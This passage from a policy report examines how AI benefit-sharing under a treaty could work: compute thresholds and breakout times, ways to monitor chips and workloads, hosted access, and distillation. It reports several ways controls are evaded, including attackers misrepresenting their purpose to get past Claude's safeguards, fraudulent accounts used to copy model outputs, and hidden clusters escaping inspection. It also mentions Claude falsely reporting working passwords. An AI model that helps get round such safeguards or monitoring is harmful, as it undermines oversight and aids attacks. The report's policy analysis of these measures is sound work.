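|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered chips | The recipient | The recipient, or inspectors if the treaty gives them the power | The chips, and any models trained on them |
| International pool | The pool's managers, on the host country's territory | The managers, unless the host takes over | Any models already downloaded |
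| Cloud credits | The cloud provider | The provider, or the government that regulates it | Any models already downloaded |

### How quickly shared chips could train a banned model

Scher and colleagues' draft sets its limits by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Developers could train without approval below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴, the draft bans training, apart from the exceptions for activities such as medical technology. For further training of models that existed before the agreement, the ban starts at 10²³.

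The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

The time a cluster needs to reach one of these limits is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

The draft counts an H100 as performing 990 trillion operations a second. In practice, chips achieve only a share of that speed, called utilisation, because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table gives the same calculation for other clusters.

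| H100 chips | Approval needed (10²²) | Ban on retraining older models (10²³) | Ban on new models (10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would need two years, not five, to reach the ban's threshold. They assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed. Those assumptions would divide every time in the table by 2.5.

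These figures are a rough counterpart to nuclear breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough material for one bomb after deciding to break its commitments. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal aimed for about a year, to give other governments time to react. A state with 1,000 H100s could cross the draft's limit in a month. Under the draft, parties would update their chip registers every 90 days. A state could finish a banned run between two updates, so catching it in time would require continuous monitoring.

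A recipient could also hide chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A recipient that diverted 1,000 delivered chips to a secret site might therefore complete a banned run before anyone found the chips.

The comparison with uranium is loose, though, because physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the drafters chose 10²⁴ operations as a cautious limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that. A state that crossed the limit would have broken the treaty, but with 2025 methods it would probably not have built anything very dangerous. By Belfield's figure, training GPT-4 took 20 times as many operations as the limit, which would take 1,000 chips about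 19 months. The limit becomes less cautious as better methods let developers do more with each operation.

A state can also start from an open-weight model. Its position would then be closer to that of Iran with its stockpile of 60% enriched uranium, because most of the work would already be done. With 1,000 chips, it would take three days to reach the limit the draft sets on retraining older models.

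Stopping a violation is also harder. Inspectors can undo progress by seizing half-enriched uranium, but the owner of a half-trained model can copy the file and continue training elsewhere. However, the calculation leaves out the data, skilled staff and failed attempts that a real project involves, which could add far more than 29 days for a country with little experience.

Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan in which governments would get rid of existing chips and the industry that makes them. A country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed for a breakout. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using AI, and they rely on monitoring to make up for the shorter warning time. A clause that delivered chips to more countries would make the plan depend more on that monitoring.

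### Checking what the chips are doing

No single method can show that a cluster is running only approved workloads, so most proposals combine several.

| Method | What it can detect | What it reveals about the user | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Barred customers and hidden owners | Identity, ownership and stated purpose | In use |
| Classifying jobs by their computing pattern | Jobs that look like large-scale training | How much computing the user does and when | Prototyped |
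| Limits on links between chips | Nothing directly, but they slow large training runs | Almost nothing | Used in past export rules, proposed for treaties |
| Logs that inspectors can re-run | False descriptions of a job | Code, data and often the model | Proposed, with early prototypes |
| Inspectors on site | Missing, extra or altered equipment | The layout and contents of the building | Routine for nuclear sites, proposed for AI |
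| Controls built into chips | Chips that have moved or are running when they should be idle | Location and activity, depending on the design | Basic security features in use, stronger controls proposed |

*Customer checks* resemble those that banks carry out. The provider asks who the customer is, who owns it and how it plans to use the computing power. The checks are cheap and stop some obvious problems, but they help little if a government describes its plans honestly and later changes them.

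*Classifying jobs* is possible because training and ordinary use load a cluster differently. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, and the chips exchange a lot of data because they must keep combining their results. When people use a chatbot, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and demand rises and falls with the time of day. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could use such differences to check that nobody is training high-risk models on shared machines. Power meters and network counters can detect much of the pattern without anyone reading the user's data.

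*Limits on links* between chips use the same difference. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. Chips connected by slow cables can still run models but are poorly suited to training large ones. This method protects privacy well because nobody has to look at the work.

The United States has already tried something similar with export controls, with discouraging results. In 2022 it limited the link speed of advanced chips sold to China, so Nvidia made the H800, a version with slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. A treaty could set a much lower limit, but that would also slow approved workloads, because the largest models run across many chips even in ordinary use.

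Re-running logged jobs is the most direct check on whether an operator has described its work honestly. The operator records what it ran, and inspectors repeat parts of the job to see whether they get the same result. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website would have the international agency do this at its own facility.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a sample of the work. Suppose an operator divides a month's work into 700 hourly segments and misreports 5% of them. If inspectors re-run 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, and the re-runs would use roughly 9% of the original computing. They would be much less likely to catch an operator that lied about a single hour, but an hour of computing matters less. But the check covers only the chips the operator has declared, and it assumes that repeating a job gives a result close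 enough to the original to compare.

*Inspectors on site* can count chips, check seals and make sure nobody has bypassed a power meter. They cannot see what a chip is calculating, so they mainly make the other methods more trustworthy. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any monitored cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Nuclear inspection is a precedent for work on this scale, as the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

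*Controls built into chips* could eventually replace some of the inspectors. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

Such controls are not yet reliable enough to use against a government. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal versions would take two to five years to develop, even if governments trying to defeat them faced serious consequences when caught. Less secure versions could be available within months. More than a year after that estimate, they knew of no significant progress. They expect that chip owners could get round current remote monitoring technology, so their draft begins with inspectors on site. If the available methods could not give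 enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Why training is harder to recognise than it was

Reinforcement learning has made training look more like ordinary use. In older methods, the chips updated the weights after every batch of text, so they exchanged data almost constantly. In reinforcement learning, the model might write 16 attempts at a math problem, each several thousand words long, before the software scores them and updates the weights.

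Generating the attempts can take most of the computing. The chips doing this run a model and produce text, just as they do for a paying customer. They need to communicate with each other less than in older kinds of training, so limits on the links between them are less of an obstacle. Developers also use models to write material for later training, which looks like any other writing while it is being produced.

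The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, so the operations used to generate attempts presumably count towards the 10²⁴ limit, but they are hard to measure. A monitor that counted only weight updates could greatly underestimate the total, while one that treated all heavy text generation as training would raise false alarms about popular chatbots.

To tell the two apart, inspectors need to know what happens to the text afterwards. They could check logs for this, or check whether a model's weights have changed. Both require much closer access than reading a power meter. Current methods could probably detect a very large run by an operator that was not trying to hide it, but they are much less reliable for smaller runs or against a determined state.

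Scher and colleagues point out that it is much easier to check whether somebody is creating a new model than to check that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. Approving a workload as "ordinary use" would therefore not remove the risk of harmful use.

### What the United States already requires

Governments already attach conditions to computing power, mainly through export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets the most important ones, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips.

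In 2024 BIS extended a scheme for pre-approved buyers to foreign data centres. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, a data centre that meets strict requirements, including high standards of physical and computer security, can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A much broader system followed in January 2025, which gave countries and companies access to large clusters if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to the same firm's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That came fairly close to a benefit-sharing bargain, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

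The Gulf states have since negotiated access case by case. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions are better suited to preventing theft and resale than to limiting what the buyers use the chips for.

US export policy towards China has both tightened and loosened. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused with a case-by-case review. The conditions published in the US Federal Register cap total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers in the United States. Buyers must also check their own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

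Until November 2026, these controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent the same chip in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November, narrows that exemption. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round restrictions on shipping chips.

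According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

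An H100 has 15,840 of these units by the MIRI draft's definition, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 39 days to reach the amount of training computation that the draft bans. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power for a banned run without triggering the new requirement. BIS did not design the rule to enforce such a ban, and the draft is much stricter. Its monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is about 47 times lower than the rule's threshold.

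The American rule also depends mostly on who the customer is. Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese hospital group to read X-rays would generally raise the same licensing problem as renting them to a Chinese AI developer. Morrison Foerster do mention an exception for commercial recommenders, the software that suggests videos or products. That sounds closer to an approved workload. A benefit-sharing clause would need many more such distinctions, and governments have little experience of enforcing them.

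### What monitoring costs the recipient

Many countries want compute so that they depend less on foreign technology, but monitoring can undercut that aim. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to put pressure on weaker ones. A supplier that can see and stop a country's computing jobs has an obvious way to apply that pressure.

Suppose a government receives 1,000 H100s and wants to train a model in its national languages. The training would pass 10²² operations after seven hours, so it would need approval under Scher and colleagues' draft. The government would have to submit its training code and let officials examine all its data, which might include medical or tax records. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission or demand changes, and the coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training.

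The draft includes some protections. Officials would see the data under supervision, with a record of what they looked at, and inspectors could not remove storage devices. The website draft is slightly less burdensome for recipients, because a single international agency would review the request, which would normally count as approved if the agency did not respond within 30 days. But a recipient would still need outside permission for a fairly ordinary national project.

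Unequal treatment could add to the resentment. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. They concede that other countries might see this as unfair. Countries with large military computing programmes would probably benefit most from the lighter checks, while a recipient with one civilian cluster might have inspectors there permanently.

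This objection is strongest for countries that want to train models. A country that mainly wants to run existing models could accept slow links and power meters, which reveal little about its citizens or companies. Negotiators could offer these measures as the standard arrangement and reserve more intrusive checks for states that ask to do more.

Recipients might also find an international pool easier to accept if they could vote on how its managers allocated computing time and checked jobs. They would not get that say by renting from a foreign company. The other members could still vote against a recipient's projects.

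## Sharing outputs and services instead of capability

Suppliers could avoid many of these disputes over monitoring by keeping the chips and models and sharing only what the models produce. Hospitals already buy medical isotopes from foreign reactors under a similar arrangement. Several AI proposals would also give recipients the benefit without the means of producing it.

The table orders the possible offers by how much AI work the recipient could do with what it gets.

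| What the recipient gets | What the supplier keeps | How supply ends | What the recipient lacks, compared with holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | All of the technology | The donor stops paying | Any AI system, unless it can buy one |
| Finished products, such as a vaccine or a crop variety | The model, and the choice of which problems to work on | The supplier stops delivering new ones | The means to tackle the next problem itself |
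| Narrow applications for health or farming | The general model behind the application, if there is one | The supplier closes the account, unless the application runs on local machines | Help with anything outside the application's purpose |
| Answers from a hosted general model | The weights, the chips and a record of use | The provider closes the account | Privacy, and the freedom to alter the model |
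| Hosted access with fine-tuning | The same, plus the adapted weights | The provider switches off the adapted model | The option of moving the adapted model elsewhere |
| Hosted agents that carry out long tasks | The weights and a log of the agent's actions | The provider halts the agent, even halfway through a task | Certainty that the work will be finished |

### Money and finished products

Money is the lowest-risk offer as long as export controls limit what the recipient can buy. Donors could earmark it for clinics or power lines, but the government could then spend what it had budgeted for those on something else. Dennis and colleagues also mention paying individuals directly, which would keep most of the money from going to the government.

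Recipients have more reason to worry about whether the money will arrive. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a set fraction of world economic output. They would sign before making such profits, while the promise seemed cheap. OpenAI began with a similar rule that sent returns above a cap to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop it. Governments are not much more reliable. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A state that gave up AI development in return for annual payments would depend on foreign parliaments continuing to vote for them.

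With finished products, the supplier does the AI work and delivers the result. Governments could encourage this by promising in advance to buy a set quantity of, say, a malaria vaccine if a company develops one. The recipient would get most of the health benefit and learn little about the AI that helped design the vaccine. But it would have to wait for others to work on its problems, and a foreign company might never take an interest in a crop disease confined to one region.

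### Applications before general models

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications for healthcare, farming and public services. They think these have clear benefits and raise fewer security concerns than general-purpose systems, which governments could discuss in the meantime. Infrastructure matters because hosted services are of little use without reliable internet access, which about a third of the world's population lacks.

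This is sensible advice, but people use "narrow" for two different things. Some narrow applications are small models trained for one task, which can run on a phone in a clinic with no internet connection. The supplier can't switch them off remotely but rarely needs to. Others are restricted front ends to a powerful general model, and their safety depends on how well the provider enforces the restrictions.

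### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a provider might share an AI system's services without handing over the capability itself, by setting up "a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user". Use controls determine who may use the system, for what and how much. Other controls stop users from getting round those limits by altering the system or building their own version.

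OpenAI, for example, set early rules on how people could use GPT-3, a model it released in 2020. It treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses case by case. Because OpenAI hosted GPT-3, it could enforce these rules and change them later. Request quotas could also hinder distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's outputs.

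Outside programmers could build applications on GPT-3 within these rules. To make a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions, a programmer could insert each question into a template containing examples of the model declining other subjects. OpenAI could check whether the programmer had later loosened the template. In 2021 the company was still trying to keep outside developers from building open-ended chatbots, but in late 2022 it released its own, ChatGPT. The parties to a treaty that relied on narrow applications would have to resist the same commercial pressure.

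Shevlane mainly argues that a model is both information and a tool, so a provider can let people use it without giving them the information needed to copy it, much as a keycard opens only certain rooms. Sharing selected information works less well because users either know too little to run the system or enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate replies, so users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute online, which gave them full use of the model.

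Structured access can also allow some changes to a model. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies examples, and the provider checks them, trains an adapted version and keeps it on its own machines. The provider should also check that the training has not weakened the model's safeguards. The customer has to let the provider see the examples, which may be confidential. A customer who leaves can take the examples to another company but has to pay for the training again.

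Hosted agents give the recipient the most. A ministry could ask an agent to build and test a hospital booking system, a job that would otherwise need a team of programmers. The provider could review the agent's actions and stop it, but the recipient would keep whatever the agent had already built. Some of that could itself be a capability.

### What a health ministry would need

Suppose a health ministry wants early warning of epidemics, and new drugs for a strain of tuberculosis that resists the existing ones.

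Early warning of disease outbreaks does not need very advanced AI. Money can pay for laboratories and staff to report cases, and a small statistical model can flag an unusual cluster of fevers. A general model becomes necessary when nurses write the reports as free text, in several languages and with local abbreviations.

Suppose clinics send in 10,000 such reports a day, each about 500 tokens long. Dennis and colleagues give an early-2025 price of about $18 for a leading model to read a million tokens and write a million. At that price, handling the 5 million tokens of reports would have cost at most $90 a day, or about $33,000 a year, as long as the model wrote no more than it read. The provider could restrict the account to turning reports into lists of symptoms, and the ministry would lose little. If the model handled one of the languages badly, hosted fine-tuning could help. The ministry's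 main concern would probably be privacy, since a foreign company would receive patients' identifying details unless somebody removed them from the notes first.

Drug discovery is harder to keep narrow, though outputs alone can help with part of it. In 2020 DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the structure of the Covid-19 virus without giving them the system itself. The ministry could similarly send a supplier details of the bacterium's proteins and get back a list of promising compounds. But it would need to make a new request whenever those compounds failed in the laboratory.

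A specialised screening tool would let the ministry's own chemists work faster. The tool might not be safe, because the same kind of system can look for poisons. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that existing systems can invent or reinvent dangerous chemicals.

A general model becomes necessary when the work no longer consists of predictable steps, as when somebody has to read the literature, work out why a compound failed, plan the next experiment and write code to analyse the results. A hosted agent could do much of this. But an agent that can plan experiments on a dangerous bacterium draws on some of the knowledge that providers most want to withhold, and filters strict enough to stop a weapons programme might also block the ministry's microbiologists. The provider could create a less restricted tier for vetted laboratories. The tier's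 safety would depend on the vetting, and a government could later repurpose a laboratory that had passed.

### Who would run the service

Companies provide most hosted access today, and many people cannot afford it. In January 2025, a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed an institution that could extend access to these people.

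Their Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys or develops advanced AI systems and distributes them to countries that the market serves badly. It is modeled partly on Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries, and on the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel. The Collaborative could contract for access to existing AI models, pay for adaptations, set affordable prices and train users. More speculatively, it could offer membership to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI, an arrangement very close to a benefit-sharing clause.

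Ho and colleagues worry that the Collaborative they propose may find it difficult to share the most powerful systems widely "without diffusing dangerous AI technologies around the world" if those systems are general-purpose and easy to copy. The problem could be worst if members used the systems for defence, for example to find weaknesses in a power grid, because an attacker could use them too. They suggest restricting the movement of weights and excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. They also doubt that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other kinds of aid, because lack of access is only one obstacle.

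The proposal does not specify whether members would get model weights or hosted access. Shevlane sketches a hosted version, in which a central service would hold models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could use which abilities. This would partly address the complaint that structured access leaves too much power with AI companies, because the decisions would move to a body that governments could oversee.

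Other designs borrow from Intelsat, the organisation the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the system reached every inhabited continent within five years, and the rival Soviet system stayed small. Members invested capital and received satellite service and a return on their money. They also got free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which was one of the main attractions for European governments. Intelsat's success is therefore weak evidence that states would settle for a service alone.

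Forethought's later plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would offer outsiders much less technology. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the equity in a joint project, and eight or so founding allies would hold 15% between them. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights, if this were technically feasible, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to hosted models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the equity. Countries that refused would get none of this and be shut out of AI-related trade.

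The plan reserves 10% of the equity for co-operating countries, half of it divided equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would own about 0.08% of the equity. If the project paid out $100 billion in a year, that country would receive about $76 million, slightly less than a dollar per person. For most recipients, the hosted access would probably be worth far more than the dividends.

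### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Governments have already used some of these controls on frontier models. Before Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in 2026, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private groups helped test its safeguards. To use the model, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To ensure it complied, the company cut off every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials apparently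 believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding too minor to justify withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, called the order a reversal. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials had earlier stressed the value of spreading American AI abroad.

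Access returned in stages. About two weeks later, the government allowed some "trusted" American firms to use Mythos 5 again, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reported that over 100 organisations were approved. Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was still restricted at that point. The government then lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

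This was a commercial service rather than a treaty benefit, but it shows that hosted access can be stopped within hours. The control was also very blunt. A foreign health ministry that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days, with almost no notice, because of something another user might have done. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so the ministry could have switched to one of them if its software allowed.

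A benefit-sharing clause could require notice, stated reasons and an appeal before a supplier cut off a recipient. Anthropic argued for a similar legal process domestically, one that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Such a process would make the offer more attractive, but it would also delay the cutoff when the danger was real.

### What the supplier gains by keeping the model

Hosted access reduces the risk of theft more than other ways of sharing, because a developer can serve twenty governments from its own machines and remain the only holder of the weights. Each new account would still add a little risk, because intruders could use it to get in, as the Mythos Preview breach showed.

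Hosting a model also makes mistakes easier to correct. Negotiators who transfer weights have to judge the model's dangers correctly when they hand it over. With a hosted model, they can tighten generous terms if testers find a new problem, or relax strict ones as they learn how recipients behave.

The supplier can also watch for misuse but may not recognise it, because a government laboratory might ask the same questions about a pathogen whether it wants a vaccine or a weapon. The supplier can close the account to stop further help, but the laboratory keeps the answers it already has.

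## Whether access to general-purpose AI can be kept apart from capability

Sharing a service is safer than sharing a capability only if the recipient cannot turn the service into the capability. Physics helps to prevent this with nuclear power. A country that buys electricity from a neighbour's reactor can use it to run centrifuges, but still needs the centrifuges and the uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no comparable input for a supplier to withhold. A customer who lacks working attack code, for example, may get it directly from a general-purpose model.

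Even though the supplier keeps the weights, a customer with hosted access could use the model's answers to cause harm, train its own model on them, or use the hosted model to help build a rival model.

### Hosted models in cyberattacks

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude, its main family of models, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services.

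Three months later the company described a more sophisticated campaign. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude as an agent against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack. The attackers got past the safeguards by misrepresenting what the work was for. They broke into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

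Anthropic detected this campaign through its own monitoring in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days tracing its extent and closing accounts. That probably limited the damage, but some organisations had already been affected. In another case, an outside security company, Gambit, found the evidence. It reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, and Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating the findings.

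These reports show that hosted access can give an attacker practical help even when the weights stay with the provider. They cover only misuse that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often monitoring fails.

### How much models help with biology

The evidence on biology is more mixed. In April 2025 researchers at SecureBio and other organisations published a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 got 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, even though they could search the internet.

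Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which volunteers had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access averaged 25%, and those who also had the model averaged 63%. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

In laboratory work, by contrast, AI models made no measurable difference. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups spent weeks on harmless tasks that resembled steps in building a virus. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were small enough to be chance.

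The models of 2025 therefore seem to have helped people more with knowing what to do than with doing it. This offers little reassurance about sharing access under a treaty, because models have improved a great deal since then, and a government would give the model to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills that the novices lacked. For such a team, advice on why an experiment failed may be the most useful thing a model can offer.

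### When the customer is a government

Identity checks work fairly well against criminals, who have to lie about who they are. A government given access under a treaty has already passed those checks, so to detect misuse the provider has to rely on what it can see of the government's requests.

Providers can also block dangerous subjects by filtering questions and answers. In early 2025 Anthropic tested such filters and reported that they refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. For a health ministry sending 10,000 requests a day, that would mean 38 extra refusals a day. The ministry would probably get more refusals than that, because far more of its requests would involve biology. Filters meant to block help with cyberattacks could also stop the ministry from using the model to look for flaws in its own hospital software.

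A state customer may also refuse to let a foreign company read its requests, which can reveal military plans or citizens' medical histories. Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' data, and it learned from a newspaper that an Israeli military intelligence unit might be misusing its cloud. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there. Because of its promise, Microsoft checked its own business records rather than the unit's data. It found support for parts of the report and cut off some of the unit's services in September.

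One compromise is to let software screen every request and show human reviewers only the ones it flags. An international agency could employ the reviewers, so that no foreign company saw the requests. But the reviewers would still need to read the flagged requests, and a government that wanted to hide something would object to that. If negotiators grant full confidentiality, hosted access gives almost as little protection against misuse as handing over the weights, except that the supplier can still cut off access.

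### Learning from another model's answers

Even if a supplier prevents misuse of its model, another developer could still copy some of the model's capability through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the stronger one's output. Web pages used for training often give an answer without the working, and the answer may be wrong. A strong model can write out a full solution to any problem the developer chooses. Training on thousands of these solutions makes the weaker model more likely to take the same steps on new problems. The developer can also use the stronger model to set practice tasks or mark the weaker model's attempts.

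AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies doing it with a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24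 hours.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says these companies took billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls the practice the "core" of their development strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model partly on outputs from Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic was keeping customers' data to look for misuse.

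China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

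The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong, because Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers and other companies saw the same activity. The claim that copying is the core of Chinese AI development is weaker. The advisory's list of models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than six months after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole.

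The American response has been cautious. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put the companies on its trade blacklist over distillation or adopted a comprehensive policy on it. Washington has relied more on technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American open-weight models.

### How much ability transfers

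DeepSeek's R1 paper contains one of the clearest measurements of how much capability distillation transfers, made with models the company was free to use. DeepSeek took a model with 32 billion weights and trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its own larger models. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. The same small model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone.

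This took very little computing. Training needs roughly six operations per weight for each token. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the run needed:

6 × 32 billion weights × 8 billion tokens ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave at most sixteen H100s unmonitored, and that many could complete this run in about three days. The run would also use far fewer than the 10²² operations at which the draft starts to require approval.

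The small model was one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that training took more than 2,000 times as much computation as the distillation. A recipient could skip that training by downloading an open-weight model, but it could not get a strong student from a weak one. In 2023, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that weak models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy.

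Skill at competition mathematics is also unusually easy to transfer, because a written solution contains nearly everything a student needs. An agent's skill at a week-long project is harder to copy from a log, because much of it is choosing what to try when something unexpected happens. Still, several of the campaigns against Claude targeted coding and agentic work, so their organisers evidently thought these skills would transfer too.

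Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales. Anthropic agrees, but argues that the limits are still worthwhile because large-scale copying requires advanced chips. Both can be right, since chip controls would slow a company that wanted to match the best models in everything but do little to stop a government that wanted one specific skill.

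### Why rate limits miss a national customer

The accounts in Anthropic's disclosure averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might make. Only a very strict limit on each account could have stopped the copying. Providers instead look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic describes the signs as large volumes on a few subjects, repetitive requests, and content especially valuable for training.

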